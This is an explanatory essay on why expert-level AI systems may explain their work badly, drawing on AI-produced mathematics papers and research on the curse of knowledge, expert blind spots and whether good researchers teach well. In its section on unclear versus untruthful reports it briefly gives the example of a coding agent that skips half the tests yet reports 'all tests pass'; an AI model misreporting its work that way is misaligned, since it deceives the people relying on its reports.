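# Why expert-level AI systems may still communicate badly, and the comparison with brilliant researchers who lecture poorly

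## What it means for capability and communication to come apart

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI GPT models that run ChatGPT, are AI systems that produce text. The strongest can now prove theorems that specialists had pursued for years, and can work for hours on a software project with little help. Yet many readers find these systems' accounts of their work dense, oddly phrased or full of references to things the readers have never seen. Solving a problem and explaining the solution seem to be different skills, and it isn't obvious that a system that is very good at the first should also be good at the second.

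On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, most of them the work of an unreleased model. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimization problems it is intractable to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The certificate covers the full statement and, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), runs to 475 files.

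The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards that proof for years, so she was unusually well prepared to read the paper. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes what she texted her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that night. The paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It named earlier results without explaining why they applied despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She then asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what one central construction was for, and Astra gave her a reasonable statement by combining claims from all over the paper. This is one reader's experience on one evening, and some of the difficulty surely came from the mathematics, which involved a construction she called alien. But the paper also made her task harder by scattering the parts of the statement she needed.

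AI systems can also do capable work and report on it poorly. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked Anthropic's model Fable to write a 19-page design document and then carry it out. It worked for nine and a half hours and built a program for comparing human and AI judgements, which Mollick thinks researchers had needed for years. Its progress reports were still in what Mollick calls the same weird style, nicknamed "Claudish". The computer scientist Yuntian Deng built a translator for Claudish that has drawn over a million views, according to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*.

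### What the two words mean and how to measure them

Capability here means how well a system solves problems in a field, judged by whether its answers are right. Communication means how well a given reader understands and can use what the system writes. The two separate when they don't improve together.

Capability is easier to score than communication, though somewhat harder than it looks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after OpenAI's release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean can guarantee that a proof proves the formal statement, but a person who understands both that statement and the original problem has to check that they match.

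How well a text communicates depends on the reader. Astra could use the Unique Games paper, for example, but Moshkovitz could not on her own. The most direct test of communication is to see what people have learned from a model. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) ran such a study in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, with 118 participants who began by working out ideas together with a model. Another method is to listen to people think aloud while they try to understand something. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) describes doing this in the 1980s with programmers as they maintained software, and hopes that some of what he learned about programs will carry over to proofs.

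Both methods are slow and need people, so researchers often measure the text instead. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier experiments had tied to slow or effortful reading, such as rare word pairs, three or more nouns in a row, and long gaps between grammatically linked words. These counts are quick and repeatable, but they only measure sentences, and a reader who doesn't know what a report is about can still get lost even if every sentence is easy.

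A comparison with human writing has a similar limit. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the same propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, which holds the subject fixed. In earlier results cited in the paper, AI proofs resemble one another nearly twice as much as they resemble human proofs, and the two kinds are more likely to diverge when the proof is more complex. This is good evidence that models prove things differently, but it doesn't show whether their proofs are harder to follow.

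Size is a separate obstacle. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) points out that many AI-powered proofs are too big for humans to digest. The complaint about communication applies to the accompanying paper, which people are meant to read, and not to the length of the 475 Lean files, which nobody expects to read for pleasure or instruction.

### Three claims that sound alike

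Someone who says that capability and communication "come apart" may mean that the two correlate imperfectly, that a system can be strong in one and weak in the other, or that improving one worsens the other. People switch between these meanings, though each requires quite different evidence.

Imperfect correlation is the mildest form of gap between capability and communication. Suppose the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 across many models and each followed a bell curve. A model two standard deviations above average in capability would then, on average, be only one standard deviation above average in communication. About one such model in eight would explain things worse than the average model, even if nothing were reducing its clarity.

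To establish a figure like this, researchers would have to score many models on both capability and communication, using the same tasks and the same kind of reader. They would also have to know how noisy their tests are, because noise alone lowers a correlation. If half the variation in scores on a communication test is luck, two perfectly correlated skills will show a correlation of about 0.7 at most.

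One good case is enough to support the claim about a single system, but there must be evidence that the reader's failure to understand wasn't due to the difficulty of the subject alone. The natural check is to give the same reader a different explanation of the same material. Moshkovitz's exchange with Astra comes fairly close, although it covers only one construction and she judged her own understanding.

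It is also unclear whether the model that wrote the paper could have explained itself better. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's proofs came with the prompts that produced them. For the rest, outsiders can't see whether anyone asked the model to write for a human reader. If no one did, the model may be better at explaining than its paper suggests.

A trade-off between capability and communication is a causal claim, so testing it requires changing one and measuring the effect on the other. Comparing a strong model with a weak one isn't enough, because the two will differ in many other ways. Clark and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They trained a small open model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, and in some runs they added a length penalty, which reduces the training reward for each extra word or token (a word or piece of a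 word). The model could still do the task, but the larger the penalty, the more often it chose the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, for instance by leaving out an optional "that".

The experiment is strong causal evidence that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar. But the experimenters varied only that pressure. To show a trade-off between capability and communication, they would have had to make the model more capable and then find that readers understood it less. Their survey of existing models also counts against the idea that clarity must fall with each new generation, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on the features linked to reading difficulty in 19 of 21 comparisons.

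To support the claim that expert-level capability may not imply good communication, one needs an imperfect correlation between the two and one or two solid examples of an expert-level system that communicates badly. It is a much bigger claim that capability trades off against communication. A person can reject that claim, and even believe that stronger models explain better on the whole, and still hold that a particular expert-level system explains badly.

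### Unclear and untruthful

A report can also fail its reader by being untruthful, even if it is clearly written. Writing is unclear when the reader can't work out what it asserts. It is untruthful when the reader can work that out but the assertion is false, or when it omits something the system found that would have changed the reader's mind. For example, if a coding agent skips half the tests and then writes "all tests pass," its report is clear but untruthful.

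Readers often can't tell poor capability from poor communication, because nobody can check a claim without first understanding it. An engineer's post on the blog slhck.info (2026) quotes a line from Claude that begins "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The recommendation may be sound, but the person who received it couldn't judge it. Similarly, when a proof omits a step, a reader can't tell from the page whether the step was too easy to write down or whether nobody can supply it.

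Melissa Lee, in The Conversation's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), gives two examples of where this leads. A senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, had it reached him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". An editor with a pile of submissions will reject an unreadable paper just as readily as a wrong one. Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. That verdict doesn't show whether ChatGPT had spotted a real error or failed to follow the argument. A real error was possible, since by Leech and colleagues' count three of the proofs had already been withdrawn and fourteen more had needed repairs.

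Errors also get past readers who believe they have understood. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the checking system OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found no problems, but OSVerify then found an error that broke the repaired proof. Good presentation may make this worse. According to the slhck.info post, the attractive web pages that models now produce make their contents seem more credible than they often are.

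Complaints about unreadable output are therefore ambiguous evidence, since some will be about the writing and others about incorrect work. Telling them apart requires a way to check correctness without relying on the prose. The Unique Games paper is a useful case because Lean settles whether the theorem is true, so whatever still confuses the reader must come from the difficulty of the mathematics or from the way the paper presents it.

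### The earlier worry was the reverse

For most of the history of language models, people worried that they wrote fluently and understood nothing. The phrase "stochastic parrots", from 2021, described them as systems that string likely words together with no grasp of what they mean. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023; journal version 2024), Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum made the worry more precise by separating formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. They judged models surprisingly good at the formal kind and still spotty at the functional kind. They drew the distinction from neuroscience, where the two rely on different mechanisms. The standard example, recounted in *Large Language Models* (2023), is that people with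 aphasia may lose much of their language and still solve logic puzzles or compose music. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looked for the same division inside the models.

News came in November 2026 that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) used the old insult as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and had to add a note for readers who took it seriously. Kyle Mahowald also co-wrote, with two others, the study on why AI-generated language is so hard to understand.

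Mahowald and colleagues count both formal reasoning and reasoning about what other people have in mind as functional competence. A model that proves a famous conjecture but writes a proof its best-prepared reader can't follow seems to have plenty of the first and not enough of the second. The gap is now within functional competence, so the new worry isn't the exact reverse of the old one.

### How the models are trained

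A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have it guess the next word in an enormous quantity of human writing. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the text so far is "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each guess, a separate training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. The model learns to imitate human prose, and since people mostly write to be understood, it picks up many of the habits that make prose understandable.

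Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes many answers, each gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people who rate the answers, or from a second model that predicts their ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that compares a number with the known solution or runs the code to see if it passes its tests. A human rater at least has to read the answer, whereas the program's score doesn't depend on how the explanation reads. Clark and colleagues suspect that this affects the prose.

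A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including its own earlier work and the results of tools it has used, such as files it opened or programs it ran. By the end of a long job, that can be a lot of text, most of which the person waiting for the report hasn't seen.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. Scientific American describes a reasoning model as one designed to break a hard problem into steps and check its own work, which it does in the trace. Users often see only a summary. OpenAI published what it called reasoning traces with ten of its proofs, but Leech and colleagues object to the name because the texts were compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

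Most people who have been to university have probably met a brilliant researcher whose lectures were hard to follow. A common explanation is the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or will understand. Comparing AI models to these researchers implies a guess about the cause, that expertise itself makes it harder to explain things well.

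## Why people who know a subject well can explain it badly

Knowing a subject could make someone worse at explaining it in at least two ways. An expert may leave out a step she could easily have supplied because she assumes her listener already knows it, an error called the curse of knowledge. Or she may have practised the step so often that she no longer notices taking it. A question from the listener will usually fix the first problem at once, but it may not be enough to fix the second, because the expert has to find out what she does before she can describe it.

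### Misjudging what the listener knows

The phrase "curse of knowledge" comes from economics, where theorists had usually assumed that the better-informed party to a deal can work out what the other party thinks. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested that assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real companies, with figures up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings per share. Later they showed other students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included, and asked them to guess the first group's average predictions.

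The right approach is to ignore the extra number, since the first group never saw it. To measure how far people failed to do this, the economists used a simple model:

guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (first group's prediction)

If w is 0, the informed person has ignored the extra number, and if w is 1, she guesses as if everyone had known it. Suppose the first group predicted $2.00 a share and the company went on to earn $3.00. An informed person who guesses that the first group predicted $2.40 has a w of 0.4.

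Thirty-two business students in Chicago made these guesses individually and were paid a dollar for each one within 10% of the right answer. They had seen the actual earnings, and their guesses leaned towards them. Telling 13 of these students the right answer after every guess made no detectable difference. Another 31 students guessed without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses didn't lean that way, so seeing the earnings does seem to have caused the lean.

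Camerer and colleagues then had groups of nine informed students trade an asset in a market. The asset paid exactly what the first group had predicted, so anyone who let the actual earnings sway them risked losing money. After trading, the bias was about half as large as among the students who had worked alone, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seemed roughly aware that they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers.

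The economists conclude that incentives don't reduce the bias, but their design doesn't quite support this. The bias survived modest pay, but every informed student could earn money for accuracy, so the study can't show whether it would have been worse without pay. Epley, Keysar and colleagues compared paid and unpaid participants in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), and found that paying people for accuracy reduced their egocentric errors. In any case, a lecturer at a blackboard is more like the students who guessed alone than like the traders, because she has no competing bidders to correct her estimate of what the audience knows.

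Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, shows how knowing an outcome can make an earlier clue seem obvious. Its report said that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66 a share. The remark about the acquisition stands out to someone who knows the second figure only because it explains the rise. That person may think any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back, but the first group hadn't yet seen the rise. A lecturer who knows where a proof is going can easily make the same mistake and expect students to notice a hint in its second line.

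The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Newton's (1990) Stanford doctoral thesis, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. People tapped out well-known tunes on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers chose from 25 songs, including "Happy Birthday to You", according to the retelling in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. Listeners named only three of the 120 tunes tapped, or 2.5%. The tappers had expected them to name 50%, according to the training company MindEdge.

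The usual explanation is that a tapper hears the melody in her head and can't imagine the taps without it. But the task is close to a worst case, since tapping removes the melody and the words and leaves only the rhythm, so the size of the gap isn't a good estimate of how far a lecturer misjudges a class.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) describes a larger experiment that used speech. Pairs of native Mandarin speakers, 120 in all, sat back to back. One said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and tried to convey one of four meanings by tone of voice alone, for instance anger at someone who is half an hour late. Speakers believed their listeners had picked the right meaning 70% of the time. Listeners actually did so 44% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The speakers also thought that Americans who knew no Chinese would get half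 of the phrases right from a recording, but the Americans got 35% right.

The listeners were even more overconfident than the speakers. Mandarin-speaking listeners thought they had understood 85% of the phrases. The curse of knowledge can't explain this, because a listener doesn't know what the speaker meant. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* also cites an earlier experiment in which bystanders heard the speaker and knew the intended meaning, yet overestimated the listener's understanding less than the speaker did. So part of what people call the curse of knowledge may be a more general confidence that communication has worked. This confidence makes questions from the audience an unreliable check on understanding. Speaker and listener both thought they had succeeded 61% of the time, and in about half of those cases both were wrong and neither would have had a reason to ask.

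### What changes when the person is an expert

The business students and the tappers knew one fact that someone else didn't, but they weren't experts in anything relevant. Experts have built up much more knowledge over years, which could either worsen the bias or teach them to correct for it.

In *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long a beginner would need for a task on a mobile phone. According to the course seller OpenSesame, the tasks included saving and erasing a voicemail message, and the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. In a second study, Hinds gave some people more practice than others and found the same pattern. The more expert participants also resisted the techniques she tried for correcting their estimates. She suggests that people of intermediate skill may be best at predicting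 beginners' times, perhaps because they still remember getting stuck.

Mathematics teachers show something similar. The equation 4x + 3 = 23 describes the same problem as a story in which someone pays $23 for a $3 pen and four notebooks that each have the same price. A beginner can solve the story without algebra by subtracting the price of the pen and dividing by four. But to someone fluent in algebra, the equation looks easier because it leaves out the details about notebooks.

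Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee secondary teachers to judge how hard students would find algebra problems presented as equations or in words. Trainees with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can handle problems in words. Students' results show the opposite. The pattern held across training programmes and intended teaching subjects, which makes it more likely that the trainees' mathematical education was responsible. The "expert blind spot" is this tendency to confuse the order in which a subject is organised with the order in which people find it easy to learn.

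An earlier survey fits the same account. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, had 105 teachers rank problems by difficulty. High-school teachers were the most likely to put equations first, and they predicted students' performance least accurately. They presumably knew more mathematics than the elementary teachers, but they also taught older pupils from different textbooks, so the survey can't isolate the effect of expertise. A wrong belief about what is hard would surely affect the order of a lesson and the time a teacher spends on each part, but both studies measured only beliefs and didn't observe anyone explaining anything.

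### Starting from one's own view

Psychologists often explain the bias as a failure to adjust enough. To estimate what someone else knows, a person starts from what she knows, then corrects for differences, such as his not having taken the course. She stops when the estimate seems plausible, which is usually too early. In the economists' model, w measures how far short of the other person's view she stops.

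Epley and colleagues found signs of this process. People took longer to say that another person would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way, as expected if recognizing a difference takes an extra step. Their judgements also became more egocentric under time pressure, which cuts the adjustment short.

Familiarity seems to matter as well as knowledge. In experiments by Susan Birch and colleagues (2017), students who had seen some questions before, but never the answers, thought more of their peers would know those answers. Apparently, they took the question being easy to read as a sign that the answer was common knowledge. Similarly, an expert who has used a technical term every day for twenty years could overestimate how many people know it just because it feels ordinary to her.

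The bias is hard to correct by trying, and explicit warnings about it don't help. When people try to imagine another person's point of view, they become less egocentric but not more accurate, because they replace their own view with a guess that is no better. Talking to the other person does improve accuracy. A lecturer would probably learn more from talking to two students from the class for ten minutes than from spending an hour imagining how the class will feel.

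### How well the results hold up

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published one of the most cited demonstrations of the curse of knowledge in adults in 2007. Their participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one is where the blue one was. Vicki doesn't know about the move, so she should look in the blue container. Participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34%, compared with 23% among those who knew only that Denise had moved it somewhere.

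Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with about 3,000 people. The effect was real but less than half as large, at 0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.47. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen informed participant would give a higher figure than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the biggest of the seven experiments, informed participants gave an average of 22% and uninformed participants 17%. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that the bias would affect people's judgements relatively little in real life.

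They also raise a doubt about what the task measures. In two of the experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container still gave the red one higher ratings than people who didn't know where it was. Knowing about the purple container shouldn't push anyone towards the red one, so something other than egocentrism must have affected the ratings. However, *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018) reports three more experiments of this type, with 1,308 people in total, in which the effect appeared reliably.

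The direction of the bias is fairly certain, but its size depends a lot on the task. The violin story describes exactly what Vicki saw, so it is easy to get right. In the tapping game, the tapper has almost no clue to what the listener hears. Explaining a proof to a room of strangers probably falls between the two, so nobody should use the figure from either task to estimate how badly an expert will misjudge her audience.

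### Steps that drop out of awareness

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". He called this tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person uses but can't fully put into words. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gives the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, so that the bicycle curves and pushes her upright again. How sharp the curve must be depends on her speed and how far she is leaning. Almost all cyclists follow this rule without being able to state it. Stating it wouldn't help a child to ride either, because nobody can do the calculation in time.

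Much expert knowledge was once explicit. A learner driver talks herself through every gear change, but a year later she changes gear while talking to a passenger. With practice the steps merge and need less attention, and people have poor memory for what they don't pay attention to.

Beilock and Carr tested this with golfers in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001). They asked novices and experienced players to describe how to putt in general and to recall a particular putt they had just made. The experienced players gave better general descriptions than the novices but remembered less about the particular putt. They remembered more when they used an oddly shaped putter, which forced them to pay attention again.

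In a 2012 study, surgeons explaining a procedure left out nearly 70% of the decision steps, the points where one has to choose what to do next. Writers on training often say more broadly that experts leave out about 70% of the steps, a figure that comes largely from the educational psychologist Richard Clark and his collaborators. In the study, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark and others asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory and five did so with instruments and visual aids. The tenth went through a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview about what the expert does at each step, what she looks for and how she chooses between options. An eleventh surgeon approved the resulting description,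 which became the standard for measuring what the other nine left out.

For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching how to open an emergency airway through the front of the neck, then compared what the surgeons said with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with those three and three other surgeons.

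| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

Together, that is about 60% of the list. The surgeons also explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the actions.

These are large omissions, but three surgeons is a very small sample, and the method doesn't show why a step is missing. The list combines the practice of several people, so a surgeon may have left out something that she does differently or thinks unimportant. She may have shown a movement with her hands and seen no need to describe it, or assumed that her students already knew it, which would be another case of the curse of knowledge. The interviews offer a rough way to separate these explanations. The surgeons covered 44% of the list when they described the operation unprompted and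 66% with the interviewer's questions, so they could put a good part of the missing material into words when asked. Some of the remaining third may be tacit, but the study doesn't show how much.

Restoring the steps does seem to help learners. *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training* (Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, 2013) pooled studies that compared training built on such interviews with other training, and found an average advantage of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an educational method. Some of that advantage may come from the extra care that goes into designing a course around a long interview, not from the recovered steps alone.

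### A two-line proof with its steps put back

Take the claim that if n is an odd whole number, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8. A mathematician might prove it like this:

n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), a product of two consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8.

The proof is correct and complete by the standards of the field. A reader who hasn't done algebra for some years may need something more like this:

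1. We want to know which numbers divide n² − 1. It's hard to see what divides a difference and easier to see what divides a product, so we look for a way to rewrite it as a product.
2. Multiplying out (n − 1)(n + 1) gives n² + n − n − 1, which is n² − 1. So the two expressions are equal.
3. Since n is odd, the numbers just before and just after it are even. They differ by 2, so no other even number lies between them.
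4. Call the smaller one 2k, where k is a whole number. The larger is then 2k + 2, or 2(k + 1).
5. Of the neighbours k and k + 1, one must be even. Doubling an even number gives a multiple of 4, so either 2k or 2(k + 1) is a multiple of 4.
6. The other is still a multiple of 2. A multiple of 4 times a multiple of 2 is a multiple of 8.

With n = 7, for example, the two even numbers are 6 and 8, and their product is 48, or six eights.

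The mathematician probably left steps 3 to 6 out of the short proof because of what she assumes about her reader. She knows why one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, and could explain it at once if a student asked. In step 1, however, she factors a difference of squares. She has seen so many of these that she factors them on sight, and she may never have put the reason into words. If a student asks how she knew to factor, she may well answer that it's obvious. Yet step 1 is the only step that would help the student with the next problem. It is also a decision step, the kind that the surgeons left out most.

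The longer version is worse for some readers. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments in which detailed guidance helped beginners but hindered more advanced learners, who had to read through it and reconcile it with what they already knew. A specialist who reads the six steps has to hunt for the idea that she would see immediately in the two-line proof. So whether leaving out steps is a mistake depends on the reader, and an expert who writes for other experts is right to leave out many of them.

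### Knowledge also helps

One objection is that a teacher who doesn't know a subject can't explain it at all. Someone who has only memorised the two-line proof can't supply step 5 when a student asks for it. She also can't tell whether a student who tries a different approach has found a second proof or made a mistake.

Studies of schoolteachers support this. *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement* (Hill, Rowan and Ball, 2005) found that American first- and third-graders gained more in mathematics when their teachers did better on a test of the mathematics that teaching requires, which includes explaining why a rule works and diagnosing a wrong answer. *Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress* (Baumert, Kunter and colleagues, 2010) describes a German study that tested teachers separately on mathematics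 and on how to teach it, including the errors students tend to make. Knowledge of how to teach mathematics predicted students' progress better than knowledge of mathematics did. But the two were correlated, and teachers who were weak in mathematics seldom knew much about how to teach it.

Some apparent experts explain a subject badly because they know too little about it. Graduates tend to overestimate how well they can explain topics from the field they studied, and are surprised by the gaps in their knowledge when they try. They seem not to notice how much detail they have since forgotten. These graduates may seem to suffer from the curse of knowledge when they actually need to relearn the material.

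The experiments on the curse of knowledge don't contradict this. They show that knowledge distorts one judgement, about what other people know or will find difficult, and someone who judges that badly can still explain a subject far better than someone who never understood it. More expertise could then improve explanations on balance at most levels and worsen them near the top, as Hinds's results on intermediate users might suggest. The teacher studies can't settle that, because they compare schoolteachers with one another, and few schoolteachers are research mathematicians.

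## Whether good researchers are poor lecturers

University lecturers are a better test of the stereotype than schoolteachers, because many of them do original research in the subject they teach. Academics mostly believe that research makes them better teachers. Hattie and Marsh (2004), in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching*, quoted a colleague who had called their evidence that it doesn't "total twaddle and rubbish". In contrast, one of the writers of Australia's first Good University Guide said the best advice she could give students was to avoid the university with the most research activity.

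Doing research could plausibly make someone a better or a worse lecturer. Marsh and Hattie (2002), in *The Relation Between Research Productivity and Teaching Effectiveness*, point out that active researchers know about findings that aren't in the textbooks yet and can show students how to question a result. But time in the laboratory leaves less time to prepare lectures, and the curse of knowledge may be worst in the people who know most.

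### What the correlations show

Feldman (1987), in *Research Productivity and Scholarly Accomplishment of College Teachers*, collected American and Canadian studies that compared lecturers' research with their students' ratings. The studies measured research by publications, citations, grants or the opinions of outside observers. In the 29 studies with usable figures, the average correlation was +0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Very few of the studies found a negative relationship.

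In one study of 42 science professors, students gave the more cited ones higher marks for teaching skill (a correlation of +0.37) but lower marks for rapport (−0.23). Feldman's review averages these to +0.07, which hides the difference.

Hattie and Marsh (1996), in *The relationship between research and teaching*, pooled 498 correlations from 58 studies, which they believed was close to everything on the subject. The weighted average correlation was 0.06, so research and teaching shared less than 1% of their variation. Hattie and Marsh report that the figure didn't depend on the type of university, the field or how either activity was measured. According to the blog Potions for Muggles (2015), the more active researchers did slightly better on presentation, the part of teaching closest to lecturing.

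Hattie and Marsh then studied 182 academics at a single university and found a correlation of 0.03 between teaching ratings and number of publications. They also tested Marsh's theory that the correlation is near zero because two opposite effects cancel out. In this theory, people who are good at research also tend to be good at teaching, but research takes time away from teaching. The academics who spent more time on research did spend less on teaching (a correlation of −0.33). But ability in one had no significant relationship with ability in the other, so there was no sign of the positive effect that the lost time was supposed to cancel. The academics rated their own abilities, which isn't ideal, though self-ratings would probably exaggerate the link, since some people rate themselves highly in general.

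Nearly all of this rests on student ratings, which can reflect a lecturer's popularity or easy grading. Figlio and Schapiro (2017), in *Are great teachers poor scholars?*, avoided ratings altogether. They took the records of all 15,662 first-year students who entered Northwestern University, near Chicago, between 2001 and 2008, and looked at the 170 tenured professors who had each taught at least 20 of them in their first term. They measured teaching in two ways:

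- whether a professor's students did better than expected in later courses in the same subject, given their test scores and other grades
- how many students who hadn't planned to major in the subject went on to study it in depth

They measured research by national-level honours and the h-index, which combines output and influence. A scholar with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. They compared each professor's h-index with those of colleagues in the same department because citation habits differ so much between fields.

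None of the four comparisons showed a relationship. For example, a professor at the 75th percentile for students' later grades was about one percentage point less likely to have research honours than a professor at the 25th percentile. The other three gaps were between two and four points, and they were not all in the same direction.

Figlio and Schapiro call these results "precise zeroes", which seems too strong. The standard error on that one-point gap is about seven points, so the data are consistent with anything from 15 points less likely to 12 points more likely. The study makes a strong trade-off improbable, but it could easily have missed a correlation as small as Feldman's.

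### What students rate and what they learn

Surprisingly, Northwestern's two measures of teaching were unrelated. Professors who drew students into a subject were no better than others at preparing them for later courses. It therefore matters a lot which measure a study uses. By the blog's count, 80% of the studies in the 1996 meta-analysis used student ratings as their main measure.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared students' ratings of professors with how much the students learned, using records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy is unusually well suited to this comparison. It assigns students to professors at random, so the keenest students can't all choose the same one. Everyone in introductory calculus takes the same exam, and the professors divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor can't raise the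 grades of her own class. Students must also take the later courses that build on calculus, even if they disliked it.

Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), but those whose students did well in later courses got worse ratings (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. The professors see the exam in advance, so some may drill their classes on what it covers, while others spend time on ideas that help students a year later. Students rate the course at the end of term, when they know how the exam preparation went but not whether they will cope with later courses such as aeronautical engineering. They may also be wrong about whether they followed a lecture, just as the Mandarin speakers in the previous section were often wrong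 when they were sure they had understood a phrase.

The effects are small, however. A calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, whether in the same course or in later ones. Ratings had a fairly consistent negative relationship with later results, but Carrell and West found no statistically significant conflict in their main model between teaching well for the current course and teaching well for later ones.

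Richard Feynman, the physicist often called the great explainer, judged his own teaching by results too. Skycak's *The Situation with AI in STEM Education* quotes his reaction to how most of his students handled the exam problems: "I don't think I did very well by the students." Only one or two dozen out of 180 had understood almost everything. If communication means that people can use what they have heard, even Feynman failed to communicate with most of his students.

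Few studies combine random assignment of students with a measure of their teachers' research, and their results conflict. *Are good researchers also good teachers?* (Palali, van Elk and colleagues, 2017) uses data from Maastricht University, where a computer assigns students to tutorial groups of up to 16 and all groups take the same exam. Master's students got higher grades when their tutor had published in better journals, but the number of publications made no difference. Undergraduates gave such tutors lower ratings. Palali and colleagues also describe a study at Bocconi University in Italy, in which professors with a higher h-index were less effective teachers. When the researchers used yearly citations instead, the result changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. *Teaching quality and academic research* reports a mild positive link between publications in top journals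 and students' later performance. In *Are Professors Worth It?*, a tutor's academic rank made no difference to students' grades, then or later.

Being a good researcher seems to help teaching more when the students are advanced. Palali and colleagues cite an earlier study from Rotterdam in which better researchers got worse ratings in first- and second-year courses and better ones in third-year and master's courses. This would be expected if experts misjudge beginners more than they misjudge students closer to their own level. But the Rotterdam researchers may simply have been teaching their own specialities to the older students. The Maastricht design rules that out, though it covers tutors leading discussions. Palali and colleagues could also match students to tutors only if the students had filled in an evaluation form.

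### Why there are still so many brilliant bad lecturers

A near-zero correlation between research ability and lecturing ability means that plenty of brilliant researchers will lecture badly.

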